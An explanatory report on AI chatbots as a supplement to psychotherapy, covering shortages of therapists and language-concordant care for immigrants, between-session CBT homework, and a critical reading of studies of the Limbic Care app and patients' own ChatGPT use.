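# AI chatbots as a supplement to therapy: access, support between sessions and language barriers for immigrants

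## Who goes without therapy, and what is a chatbot meant to add?

A mental health chatbot is a program that converses with a person, in text or speech, about anxiety, low mood, sleep and similar troubles. Some teach exercises from psychotherapy. Others, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose products that people talk to about their problems, though they were not designed as treatment. A chatbot can replace a therapist or supplement one, meaning that a person uses it before or alongside human care. People are interested in chatbots as a supplement mostly because there are too few therapists, therapists see a patient for perhaps an hour a week, and few of them speak immigrants' languages.

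### How many people go without care

In 2024, some 62 million adults in the United States had a mental illness, and 48% of them received no treatment. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, part of the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), published these survey figures in *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025*. Of the 29.5 million who went untreated, only 6.1 million felt that they needed care they were not getting, so more therapists alone would not bring in the rest.

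The most quoted US figure is HRSA's count of people who live in areas short of mental health professionals. At the end of 2025 it was 137,133,953, about 40% of the population, across 6,807 designations, according to *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, a table that the health policy organisation KFF compiles from federal data. The 2024 count was about 122 million, according to the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health (2026). HRSA generally designates an area when it has 30,000 or more people per psychiatrist (20,000 where need is unusually high). Many designations don't count psychologists, counsellors and clinical social workers, who do much of the talking therapy. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people are unable to find a therapist, since some shortage areas may have good psychologists and therapists elsewhere may be full.

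Psychologists are also in short supply, especially in rural counties. HRSA reports that 45% of rural counties had no psychologist in 2021, compared with 16% of urban ones, and that six in ten psychologists do not accept new patients. The average national wait for behavioural health services is 48 days, according to a National Council for Mental Wellbeing figure cited by HRSA. HRSA projects that, if present patterns continue, there will be enough psychologists to meet 48% of demand in 2038.

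Adults in England wait less. NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme for anxiety and depression, received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, and 89.1% of the patients who completed a course had started within six weeks, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). That percentage omits everyone who gave up or was still waiting. At the end of 2025, 118,988 referrals had not yet led to a first appointment, according to *Mental Health Services* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question. Children wait far longer. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reports a median wait of 321 days among those still waiting for a first contact with community services in the three months to January 2026. Treatment is also short. Talking Therapies patients had 8.6 sessions on average,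 so they are without a therapist for nearly all of each week during treatment and for the months afterwards.

In poorer countries, therapy may not be available at all. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Low-income countries spend as little as four US cents per person on mental health, while rich ones spend up to $65. The same release estimates that fewer than 10% of affected people in low-income countries receive care, but this estimate is for psychosis and uses data from only 22 countries. Low- and middle-income countries host 71% of refugees and others who need international protection, according to WHO's *Refugee and migrant mental health* (2025), which puts the total number of forcibly displaced people in 2024 at 123.2 million. Depression, anxiety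 and post-traumatic stress disorder are more common among refugees and migrants than in host populations.

### The barriers that immigrants meet

US agencies use the term limited English proficiency for people who speak English less than "very well". This group includes 16 million Spanish speakers and nearly a third of Asian American adults. Care from a clinician who speaks their language well, called language-concordant care, would serve them best.

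Therapy in Spanish is hard to find in the United States. The usual figure, repeated in *Reach, Engagement, and Acceptability of a Subclinical Telehealth Service for Spanish-Speaking Adults* (Arévalo Avalos, Fu and colleagues, 2025), is that 5% of US psychologists offer services in Spanish. NNED's *Hispanics/Latinxs Face Growing Mental Health Care Crisis* (2019) traces a figure of 5.5% to a survey that the American Psychological Association released in September 2016, so the number is old and gives only an order of magnitude. *Provision of Non-English Language Services in U.S. Mental Health Facilities* reports that in 2018 about a third of US mental health facilities had multilingual staff who provided treatment in Spanish. Both figures can be right, since a facility is counted even if it has only one bilingual counsellor, who may have no room for new clients.

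For *Access challenges for patients with limited English proficiency* (Uscher-Pines, Kapinos and colleagues, 2023), researchers posed as new patients who wanted medication for depression. In February and March 2023 they called Californian clinics for low-income patients, each clinic once in English and once in Spanish. At the 239 clinics where at least one caller reached a scheduler, 62% of the English calls and 41% of the Spanish calls got as far as appointment details. In 43 Spanish calls the scheduler hung up or said that nobody could speak Spanish, which never happened in the English calls. The wait for those who got through averaged 36 days in either language. The callers asked for a prescriber, so the wait for talking therapy may differ. California has more language-access laws than any other state, so the calls might well have gone worse elsewhere.

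Few US mental health facilities offer treatment in Asian languages. Suryavanshi, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *Access to Mental Health Treatment Services in Asian Languages*, followed 3,847 facilities that appeared in the federal directory every year from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, 80.5% offered treatment in a language other than English, including sign language, but 5.6% offered it in any of nine Asian languages, down from 6.9% in 2021. Of 57 counties where more than 5% of residents spoke an Asian language and had limited English, 35 had no facility offering treatment in any of the nine. The study's estimate of need is rough because the census category it used for South Asian languages also includes many European ones. Its estimate of supply is probably too high, since some facilities that answered "yes" may rely on interpreters.

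Interpreters help, but patients have complaints about them. In *Confianza, culture, and care*, an interview study of Latinos with serious mental illness, one man described clinics where no one spoke Spanish and patients were put on the telephone to an interpreter whose own Spanish was poor. Nasir (2026), drawing on work with migrant communities, writes in *The right to be heard* that an interpreter who shares the patient's background can ease distress but can also make the patient worry about privacy, particularly where mental illness carries a strong stigma. Some people therefore prefer an interpreter from a different but related linguistic background.

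English speakers are nearly twice as likely as Spanish-speaking adults to use mental health care, according to research cited in *Usability, Relevance, and User Engagement* (Wright, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The national gap by ethnicity is narrower. *Preliminary Evidence of Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Benefit of a Culturally Responsive Mental Health Engagement Program* reports that 47.4% of Hispanic adults with a mental health condition received treatment in 2023, compared with 58.7% of non-Hispanic White adults. But the Hispanic figure combines immigrants with people born in the US, and their language needs differ. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of foreign-born Latino adults preferred a Spanish-speaking provider, compared with 12% of those born in the US. Averages for the whole ethnic group therefore probably understate the barriers that newly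 arrived Spanish speakers face.

Cost keeps both citizens and immigrants out of therapy. Among US adults with a mental illness who felt an unmet need for care, 65% named cost as a main reason. Insurance often doesn't help, because many therapists don't join insurers' networks. In 2016, only 19% of mental health providers other than physicians took part in any network on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy subsidised private insurance. Uninsured people, including many Spanish speakers, pay the full price.

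Shame and fear also keep some people from seeking therapy. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues describe people who avoid care because they fear being ostracized or see needing help as weakness. WHO names confidentiality concerns as a common obstacle for refugees and migrants, and lists uncertain legal status, detention and possible deportation among the stresses they face. A person in that position has reason to ask who will see the therapist's notes. None of the figures above measures how many people avoid therapy because they fear the immigration authorities.

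### Which of these barriers a chatbot could lower

Chatbots have obvious advantages in access. They have no waiting list, and users don't have to get past a scheduler who might hang up on them. They are available at any hour, many cost little or nothing, and the newer ones reply in dozens of languages. Someone who would be ashamed to speak in front of an interpreter from the same town can type alone.

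A chatbot does not remove other barriers. It cannot prescribe the medication that the callers in California asked for. It cannot secure housing, work or a residence permit, and WHO counts insecurity in all of these as a contributor to poor mental health. Escalation, which means passing a user at risk from the chatbot to a person or crisis service, requires someone who speaks the user's language, and a chatbot cannot supply that person. NRI's *Crisis Services Workforce Shortages and Initiatives* (2026), a survey of US states, found shortages of bilingual and multilingual workers in every crisis setting. Immigrants' fear of the authorities may even grow if a company stores their conversations with the chatbot.

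Digital care can also miss people who lack ordinary care. Patients with limited English had about half the odds of using telehealth in a Californian survey that *Explaining Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Telehealth Use with Different Levels of English Proficiency* cites, and Spanish speakers had over ten times the odds of needing help to log on. Wright and colleagues studied a free Californian website of mental health resources, available in 13 languages and designed with help from community organisations. Latino adults who preferred the English version still had almost 14 times the odds of reporting greater comfort with the site than those who preferred Spanish. The estimate is imprecise, since only 39 of the 131 participants preferred Spanish, and results for a website of links may not apply to chatbots. A lack of phones does not explain the difference, since about 93% of Latino adults own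 a smartphone. All the participants also had internet access, and most came through an organisation's email list, so the sample probably missed people with the least digital experience.

A chatbot fluent in Spanish or Arabic can still misunderstand a user's distress, because cultures have idioms of distress, customary ways of expressing suffering that may not match a diagnosis. In parts of Latin America and the Caribbean, for example, people speak of an *ataque de nervios*, an episode that can involve crying, trembling and shouting after a family shock. A chatbot can translate the phrase as "attack of nerves" and respond as if the user had described a panic attack, which is not quite the same thing.

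### What the programs do

Most treatment chatbots use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on thoughts and behaviour. A patient who thinks "everyone at work despises me" learns to write the thought down, look for evidence on both sides and test it, perhaps by starting a conversation at lunch. Patients do much of this at home between appointments. This between-session work, which includes exercises, monitoring and practice, suits software because it is repetitive and follows a set form. Guided self-help is an older, related approach in which a person works through a book or online course and has brief, regular contact with a trained helper.

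A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree of messages that its makers wrote in advance. If the user taps "anxious", for example, the program displays a question about what happened, then offers a breathing exercise or a thought record. Clinicians can read every message before any patient does. But a user who writes something the makers didn't foresee gets a reply that doesn't fit, and every new language needs its own translated script.

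A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text. It generates each new reply piece by piece, using probabilities learned in training and taking account of the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. It can therefore follow a complicated story in several languages, but nobody can check all its replies beforehand. Some developers combine an LLM, which interprets the user's message, with a library of approved replies from which the program chooses. The term "AI chatbot" covers scripted programs, LLMs and combinations of the two, so a trial of a scripted program from some years ago is weak evidence of ChatGPT's benefits or harms.

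### Four ways to use one

The same program can do quite different jobs, depending on where the user stands in relation to human care.

- Before therapy, the user is on a waiting list or has not yet decided to ask for help. The chatbot can explain what therapy involves, collect information for the first appointment and teach simple exercises. It should not become a reason to give up the place in the queue.
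- Between sessions, a therapist is already treating the user. The chatbot reminds, records and helps with the exercises, and the therapist can correct what goes wrong, at least if the therapist knows about it; some patients use ChatGPT this way on their own initiative.
- After therapy, the course has ended and the user wants to keep up the skills and notice early if symptoms return.
- Where no therapist is available, the user has no appointment to wait for. This comes closest to replacement. It remains a supplement only if some route to a person exists, such as a health worker or a helpline.

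A good result in one of these situations does not show that a chatbot will work in another. A student who practises CBT exercises between weekly appointments has someone who can notice if they get worse, while a refugee alone with a phone may have no one to do that.

### How researchers measure the benefit

Trials mostly use two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety. The patient scores each question from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the maximum scores are 27 and 21.

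| Severity | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

A score of 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 is the usual cut-off for further assessment, but a diagnosis requires a clinical interview. Services in England use a cut-off of 8 for anxiety on the GAD-7 and keep 10 for the PHQ-9. They count patients as recovered if they start at or above the cut-off on at least one scale and finish below it on both. By these criteria, 50.1% of people who completed a course with Talking Therapies in 2025–26 recovered.

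If people's symptom scores fall after a month with a chatbot, the chatbot may not be the cause, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to the chatbot or a control group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. When the control group is a waiting list, its members get nothing until the trial ends. Such trials usually find larger effects than trials against usual care or another active programme, but the comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise get nothing. To learn whether a chatbot adds anything to therapy, researchers must compare therapy plus chatbot with therapy alone.

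The effect size expresses the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. About 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An invented example:

At the end, the average PHQ-9 score was 9 with the chatbot and 12 on the waiting list. The standard deviation was 6, so the effect size was (12 − 9) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

A three-point improvement would take the average patient from moderate to mild symptoms. Among students with mild symptoms and a standard deviation of 3, the same effect size of 0.5 would be 1.5 points, which few might notice. Small trials make the estimate less certain, and researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, it includes zero, so the chatbot may have had no effect.

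Dropout can distort the result further. A review that Wright and colleagues cite found that mental health apps kept a median of 3.3% of their users over 30 days. Trials usually keep more people, but those who complete the last questionnaire may be the ones who liked the program. Careful researchers therefore analyse everyone they randomised, including those who stopped using the chatbot in the first week. This intention-to-treat analysis usually gives a smaller effect than an analysis of only the people who kept using it.

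## How does a chatbot support a patient between sessions?

Clinics that supply a chatbot mostly use it to help patients with exercises their therapist has set. Other patients use ChatGPT or a similar product to prepare for a session or review one afterwards, and the therapist may never hear about it.

### What patients do between appointments

Therapists have long called the work patients do between sessions "homework". In *Between-Session Homework in Clinical Training and Practice*, Ryum and Kazantzis (2024) advise therapists to avoid the word with patients, because some associate it with evaluation and failure. In *Supporting Homework Compliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, Tang and Kreindler (2017) divide the work into three main kinds: reading about the condition, monitoring moods and thoughts, and practising techniques for the patient's particular problem. For example, someone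 with an obsessive fear of contamination might practise touching a door handle and then not washing their hands.

Therapists often assign homework between sessions, but many don't give full instructions. *Machine Learning Model to Predict Assignment of Therapy Homework in Behavioral Treatments* reports at least one assignment in 61 of 100 recorded therapy sessions. More than a third of the assignments involved practising a technique the client already knew, such as muscle relaxation. Over a quarter involved doing something in the outside world, such as raising a sensitive subject with a partner. A chatbot can guide the relaxation, but it can only help the client prepare for the conversation. *Expanding a Health Technology Solution to Address Therapist Challenges in Implementing Homework* cites research in which only 25% of therapists reported following the recommended procedure of specifying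 how often, how long and where the patient should practise, and writing it all down. It also cites a national survey in which 93% of therapists rated their clients' adherence as low to moderate.

Patients do better when therapy includes homework. Ryum and Kazantzis, drawing on meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), put the advantage over treatment without homework at 0.53 standard deviations, a medium effect. The most cautious comparison is between versions of the same therapy that differed only in homework. For that comparison, *Where Does Change Actually Happen in CBT?* (Freeman, 2026) reports that roughly 62% of patients improved with homework and 38% without it. Those percentages were probably converted from an effect size rather than obtained by counting patients.

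Patients who do more of their homework also tend to improve more, but cause is harder to establish here. *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy* (Deane, Kazantzis and Ronan, 2000) found a correlation of 0.22 between doing the homework and outcome. *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes* (Mausbach, Moore and colleagues, 2010) pooled 23 later studies with 2,183 people and found 0.26. At that level, homework is associated with about 7% of the variation in outcome (0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07). Part of this association may arise because patients who are already recovering find the exercises easier to do.

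How well a patient does an exercise may matter as much as how many exercises they finish. *Quantity and Quality of Homework Compliance*, by Kazantzis, Whittington and colleagues, covered 17 studies and 2,312 clients. At the end of treatment, the effect size was 0.79 for quantity and 0.78 for quality (how far the client acquired the skill). At follow-up, it was 0.51 for quantity and 1.07 for quality. But only three studies measured quality, and the interval for the 1.07 runs from 0.06 to 2.08, so the idea is reasonable but supported by little data.

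The therapist's skill also matters. Ryum and Kazantzis cite studies in which patients did better when their therapists were good at choosing, planning and reviewing homework, even after allowing for how well therapist and patient got on. Kazantzis told Freeman that patients commonly skip homework because it isn't personal enough. Keith Dobson, a clinical psychologist who also spoke to Freeman, has seen perfectionists hand in thought records that run to pages, or freeze and stop. An app that simply gets patients to complete more exercises could make those problems worse.

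### How a clinic-supplied app works

Limbic Care is a phone app from the company Limbic for adults in therapy with a clinician. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Rollwage, 2025) describes its use in online CBT groups at five NHS Talking Therapies services. The groups started between October 2023 and January 2024. Patients who used the app had better results than those who used worksheets instead, but they had chosen to use it, so the app may not explain the difference.

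The therapist begins by assigning an exercise. According to Limbic, clinicians can edit activities from its library or write their own, and in the NHS groups the app held only material that the clinician had chosen. The software will deliver a poorly chosen exercise as smoothly as a good one, and therapists can choose badly. Dobson describes therapists who notice that the session is nearly over and hastily give an assignment with hardly any discussion.

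The app sends the patient notifications, which are harder to forget than a worksheet, but patients can dismiss them. Of the 244 patients whom the services offered the app, 150 used it. Among those 150, 79% were working with the materials in the first week, 42% in the fourth and 19% in the sixth. In a separate test with 113 people who had symptoms but no diagnosis, four asked for notifications better tailored to them.

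An LLM guides the patient through the exercise in a conversation. Limbic used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, with added software to keep it to the task. The patient describes a problem in ordinary words and gets a question about it, whereas a worksheet has the same empty boxes for everybody. Of the 113 test users, 30 said the main benefit was greater awareness and clarity, and 23 named coping strategies and CBT techniques. The LLM may misinterpret the problem. It may also produce a sensible conclusion that the patient accepts without learning how to reach it, and the app would still record the exercise as completed.

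Separate machine-learning models check the conversation for unsuitable replies and for signs that the patient is at risk. Limbic's research team also monitors conversations. A checking model can miss someone who hints at suicide without using the word, or interrupt someone who is describing a sad film. If developers make it more sensitive, it misses fewer patients at risk but interrupts more harmless conversations. Three of the 113 test users complained that the safety restrictions got in their way. When the model detects a real danger, somebody still has to act on the warning.

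Finally, the therapist should look at the result and discuss it at the next session. Rollwage explains how therapists assign exercises, but not what they see once a patient has finished one, and Limbic's product page doesn't make this clear either. A therapist couldn't judge the quality of a thought record from a tick beside it. Full transcripts would be too much to read, because the NHS patients averaged 23 sessions in the app, which makes over 300 conversations in one course of treatment for a group of about 14 users. A short summary would be practical if it kept the sentence that mattered. Without any of these, the patient has to remember to bring the exercise up.

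### A thought record on a Wednesday night

Marta, an invented patient, attends a CBT group on Mondays. On Wednesday afternoon her manager says, "We need to talk tomorrow." By evening Marta is sure she will lose her job. Her therapist has asked the group to complete a thought record whenever a strong worry comes up. The patient rates how firmly they believe the thought, lists the evidence for and against it, writes a more balanced thought and rates their belief in the original one again.

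| Part of the record | On paper | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "My manager is angry with me." | "My manager said we need to talk tomorrow." |
| Thought | "I'm so anxious about tomorrow." | "She is going to fire me." |
| Belief at the start | 90% | 90% |
| Evidence for | "She looked angry. I was late on Monday." | "I was late on Monday. She didn't smile." |
| Evidence against | (blank) | "She has asked to talk twice before, and both times it was about the rota. Ana was late last month and still works here." |
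| Balanced thought | "Stop worrying." | "She may be annoyed that I was late, but it could be the rota again." |
| Belief at the end | 85% | 55% |

On a paper worksheet, Marta makes a common beginner's mistake and writes a feeling where the thought should go. She can't think of any evidence against it, so she leaves the box empty and tells herself to calm down. Nothing on the sheet prompts her to try again. Her therapist could correct the mistake in two minutes, but they won't meet until Monday, four days after the talk with the manager.

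Marta types the same sentence about being anxious into the app. The chatbot acknowledges the feeling and asks what she expects to happen tomorrow, and her answer gives her a thought she can test. It then asks what the manager said. When Marta answers that she has no evidence that she won't be fired, it asks whether the manager has ever wanted to talk before, and she remembers a talk about the rota. She writes the balanced thought herself. Finally, the chatbot asks how she could check it, and she decides to write down what the meeting was about once it is over.

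A small change in the chatbot's replies would spoil this exercise. If it had written that Marta was clearly a valued employee, she might have felt better for an hour, but the program has no information about whether she is valued, and she would have practised only asking for reassurance. If she already has two written warnings and doesn't mention them, her fear is realistic and the drop from 90% to 55% is a mistake. A therapist who knew about the warnings would help her prepare for the meeting instead. If Marta had typed that she saw no point in living, the exercise should have stopped and a person should have taken over. The app can make that happen only if its safety models detect the message, and a sheet of paper can't do it at all.

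### What control software adds to a language model

With a bare LLM, which has no other software around it, nothing outside the model tracks whether Marta has listed any evidence or brings her back when the conversation drifts to her manager's character. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, Hodson and Williamson (2024) tested LLMs on the steps of her exercise: recognising an unhelpful thought, examining whether it is valid and rewording it. They found the models' suggestions reasonable but advised against relying on LLMs to lead CBT.

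Control software can do some of the work of leading a session. In a study that PsyPost covered in August 2026, a second model tracked the time and context of a session and guided the chatbot from making contact to working out the problem, then to an exercise and a polite ending. The chatbot could conduct a basic session this way but struggled to adapt to the individual. This is a natural weakness of a fixed sequence, since a patient may arrive with something more urgent than the exercise.

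Limbic's version, which it calls the Limbic Layer or cognitive layer, sits between the user and the LLM. In *Our Science*, Limbic calls it a "clinical brain" and says it has Class IIa certification, a category for medical devices of moderate risk. Limbic reports that the layer does most during structured exercises and least in open conversation. The app also has a "Let's Chat" feature for support in the moment. A patient who is upset at midnight may well choose that over a structured exercise such as a thought record, and would then get less of the layer's clinical reasoning.

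The main test of the layer is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 227 adults to talk to an LLM on its own (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same LLM with the layer, or a licensed human CBT therapist. According to the care provider Emora Health, each person had one text session, and there were six human therapists. Twenty-two clinicians then scored anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which measures skill in CBT, without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

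LLMs with the layer scored 43% higher on average than bare LLMs, and clinicians preferred them in 83% of direct comparisons. They also outscored the human therapists on every aspect of competence that the clinicians rated, including empathy and avoidance of harm. But the session participants' ratings of the AI and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

The trial is good evidence that control software improves how an LLM conducts a written CBT session. The comparison with humans is weaker, because six people can't represent the profession and typing deprived them of voice and facial expression without disadvantaging the LLM. The clinicians' blinding may also have been imperfect, because LLM prose is often easy to recognise. More importantly, they scored skill in a single written session, which can't show whether a patient like Marta feels better in three months. GPT-4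 and Llama 3 are also old models by now, so the control software could improve a current LLM less.

Rollwage and colleagues looked at longer use, in 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of a public app in North America and of NHS Talking Therapies. Among users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. But the researchers did not randomly assign exposure. The layer is most active in structured exercises, so people who kept doing exercises got more of it, and they may have been more motivated or less unwell to begin with.

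Limbic had a commercial interest in the result because it developed the layer and its researchers ran the trial. The company names no funder in its summary of the study, but it is venture-funded, with Khosla Ventures among its investors. Limbic also paid for the 2025 NHS study, in which four of the trial's nine authors declared that they held Limbic shares. Three of the four were employees and one was a paid consultant. An independent team should repeat the comparison, preferably with the human therapists holding spoken sessions.

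### When patients bring their own chatbot

Michelle Correa, a 35-year-old high school employee in the San Francisco Bay Area, sees a psychologist and also uses ChatGPT. In the Center for Health Journalism's *AI is Filling Gaps in Latino Mental Health Care* (2026), she describes rehearsing what she will say in a session and remembering afterwards what she forgot to mention. She uses ChatGPT to organise these thoughts and to ask why she reacts as she does. After contact with a former partner, she tells it what happened, and it already has the background. English is not her first language, but she mostly writes in it because she finds the Spanish answers less accurate and Mexican slang gets lost.

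A patient who spends ten minutes with a chatbot sorting out what bothers them can raise it at the start of the next session. Insel, an expert interviewed in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), thinks chatbots could complement therapy by helping patients choose topics or letting them vent about daily life.

But nobody has configured ChatGPT for Correa's treatment. Her psychologist didn't choose the questions it asks and sees Correa's answers only if she brings them to a session. ChatGPT's explanations may also contradict what the psychologist is trying to teach her. Dan Sutelman, a clinical social worker in Newton, Massachusetts, told WBUR (2026) that some adult clients had asked a chatbot about observations he made in therapy. He thinks this can undermine treatment. The chatbot has only the client's account of the session, so if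 Sutelman suggests that a client avoids conflict and the client reports this as an accusation, the chatbot will probably respond to it as one.

Surveys suggest that this use is common, though they measure it poorly. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 US psychologists in April 2026. According to its *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 35% reported having patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional, and 33% reported having patients who used it to assist their treatment. These are shares of psychologists, so a psychologist with one such patient counts as much as one with twenty. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and psychologists with strong opinions about chatbots may have been the most likely to respond. On the other hand, respondents could report only what patients had told them. Sutelman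 estimates that about 20% of his clients bring up AI.

Polls of the public include many people who have no therapist. In a KFF (2026) poll of 1,343 US adults, 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 19% among Hispanic adults, 21% among Black adults and 12% among White adults. It was 30% among uninsured people and 14% among those with insurance, so many people are probably using chatbots in place of care they can't afford. Of all those who had used AI this way, 42% later followed up with a professional. KFF conducted only 75 of the interviews in Spanish, too few to say much about Latinos who speak little English. The Center for Health Journalism cites a report in which around 10% of Latinos aged 13 to 24 had used AI for mental health support. Neither source shows how many Latino therapy patients do what Correa does.

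Higher figures come from narrower or less representative groups. Sentio's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents used LLMs for therapeutic support, but all respondents already used AI and said they had mental health problems. Ueda, in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel and found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least weekly. People who join online panels probably use more technology than other people.

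Ueda also asked whether AI had changed how often people saw a professional. Among the 511 AI users who had ever seen one, 28% reported fewer visits since they began using AI for support. Some had presumably finished treatment, and others may have lost insurance or moved, so the chatbot wasn't necessarily the reason. Still, patients can start using a chatbot in place of therapy without deciding to.

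Michigan Public reports advice for therapists to mention that many people now use ChatGPT for emotional support, ask whether the patient has tried it, and then ask what helped and what didn't. When some children struggle to talk to him, Sutelman has them take out their phones and write to ChatGPT during the session. He can then see whether the child wants information, comfort or just company, and how the child treats the chatbot compared with him.

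## Does therapy work better when a chatbot is added?

Researchers have not yet shown that adding a chatbot makes therapy work better. The most encouraging results come from NHS patients who chose to use the Limbic Care app alongside group CBT, but those patients might have done better than the others even without it. In a randomised trial of the same app without therapists, people given the app spent far more time using it than others spent on a workbook, but they improved no more. The few studies that added other chatbots to therapy were too small to settle the question or had no comparison group.

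### The NHS group therapy study

Of the 244 patients in Rollwage's study, 150 used the app and the other 94 did their exercises on paper or PDF worksheets. Clinicians had offered everyone the app at the first session. Both sets attended the same 11 online groups, which usually met six times after an initial assessment.

| Outcome | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|
| Dropped out of therapy | 23 percentage points lower |
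| Appointments missed | 15 points lower |
| Reliable improvement | 21 points higher |
| Recovery | 25 points higher |
| Reliable recovery | 21 points higher |

Reliable improvement means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Reliable recovery means a patient improved by that much and also met the NHS definition of recovery. App users had 2.8 times the odds of recovery, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

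A 25-point gain would be very large in a programme where about half of patients recover. Rollwage estimates that the app could be worth £228 per patient, by multiplying a published cost of £1,087 per reliable recovery by the 21-point difference. The estimate assumes that the app caused the whole difference.

The two groups started with similar average scores on the PHQ-9 (12.6 and 12.0) and the GAD-7 (12.0 and 12.1), and both had waited about five weeks for treatment. The app users included more women (74% against 62%) and more heterosexual people (86% against 73%), and the analysis adjusted for both differences. Most patients were White (89% of the app users and 83% of the others), so the study provides little evidence about how the app would suit immigrants. It also provides little evidence about apps that run on newer models than GPT-4.

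Six of the study's seven authors worked for Limbic as employees or paid consultants. The design would be a problem even if the team were independent, because patients chose which of the two groups they were in.

### How a useless app could look effective

Suppose the app does nothing at all. Some patients are motivated, and 70% of them recover, while only 30% of the others do. Motivated patients are also keener to try a new app, so they make up 70% of those who adopt it and 30% of those who decline. With 100 patients in each group, the results would be:

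| | Motivated | Less motivated | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adopters | 70, of whom 49 recover | 30, of whom 9 recover | 58 |
| 100 decliners | 30, of whom 21 recover | 70, of whom 21 recover | 42 |

In this invented example, adopters recover at 58% and decliners at 42%, a gap of 16 points even though the app has no effect. The gap equals the difference between adopters and decliners in the share of motivated patients, multiplied by the difference in recovery rates between motivated and unmotivated patients (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If both differences were 50 points instead of 40, the gap would be 25 points, the same as in the NHS study. Nobody measured motivation in that study, so this example can't show how much of the real gap motivation explains.

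Statistically adjusting for patients' depression scores doesn't account for differences in their motivation. Two patients can both score 12 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire even though one rearranged her shifts to attend the group and the other came because his GP insisted.

The timing of the offer could have biased the comparison further. A patient who attended the first session, disliked it and never came back had little time to install the chatbot. That person would probably count as a worksheet user who dropped out, even if they had never looked at a worksheet.

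Rollwage also reports that patients who used the app more did better. The number of exercises completed had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of therapy sessions attended and 0.18 with recovery. The latter corresponds to about 3% of the variation in recovery.

Early dropout alone can produce a correlation between completing more exercises and recovering, even if the exercises are useless. If every patient completes two exercises a week while in therapy, someone who leaves after two weeks will have completed four, and someone who stays for six weeks will have completed twelve. The second patient is also more likely to recover, because they have had four more weeks of group therapy, which does help.

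A fairer analysis would count only the exercises done in the first two weeks by patients who were still attending at that point, and compare those counts with later outcomes. This would remove the effect of early dropout, though motivation could still distort the result. Dropout may not explain the whole pattern, since the number of times patients used the app had no clear relation to how many appointments they attended (a correlation of 0.13).

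App use fell from 79% of its users in the first week to 19% in the sixth, so if the app caused a 25-point gain, most of the benefit must have come from a few weeks of practice. That's possible if patients learned a skill early and kept using it without the app, but it would be a large effect for a homework tool.

Rollwage and colleagues answer some of these concerns. The groups had similar symptoms at the start, and patients of the same services probably didn't differ much in income or education, which the researchers couldn't measure. Among the 100 patients who had used both interactive exercises and reading material about CBT, those who did more exercises relative to reading were more likely to recover (a correlation of 0.20). The researchers take this as a sign that conversation with the LLM adds to the benefit of having CBT material on a phone.

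The comparison of exercises with reading doesn't isolate the effect of the LLM. Exercises take more effort than reading, so the patients who chose them may again have been the more motivated ones, and exercises might also work better than reading if both were on paper. The researchers acknowledge that their study was observational and call for a randomised trial. But one of the key takeaways in Limbic's own summary, *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), is that the app "has a more positive impact if used more often", which the study can't establish.

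### The randomised trial without therapists

Limbic's researchers ran a randomised trial of the app, but in people who had no therapist (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*). To decide how many participants they needed, they first looked at 240 Talking Therapies patients from 2023 who had completed at least two appointments. Of these, 147 had chosen to use Limbic Care and 93 had not. The two groups differed by only 0.8 points on the GAD-7 in their average change in anxiety, and by 6 percentage points in their share of missed appointments.

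These patients may overlap with those in the NHS study, which makes the small difference surprising. If individual results had a standard deviation of 5 points, a shift of 0.8 would move only about six patients in 100 across a cut-off, far fewer than 25. One possible reason is that the planning data left out people who quit almost at once, many of whom may have been non-users.

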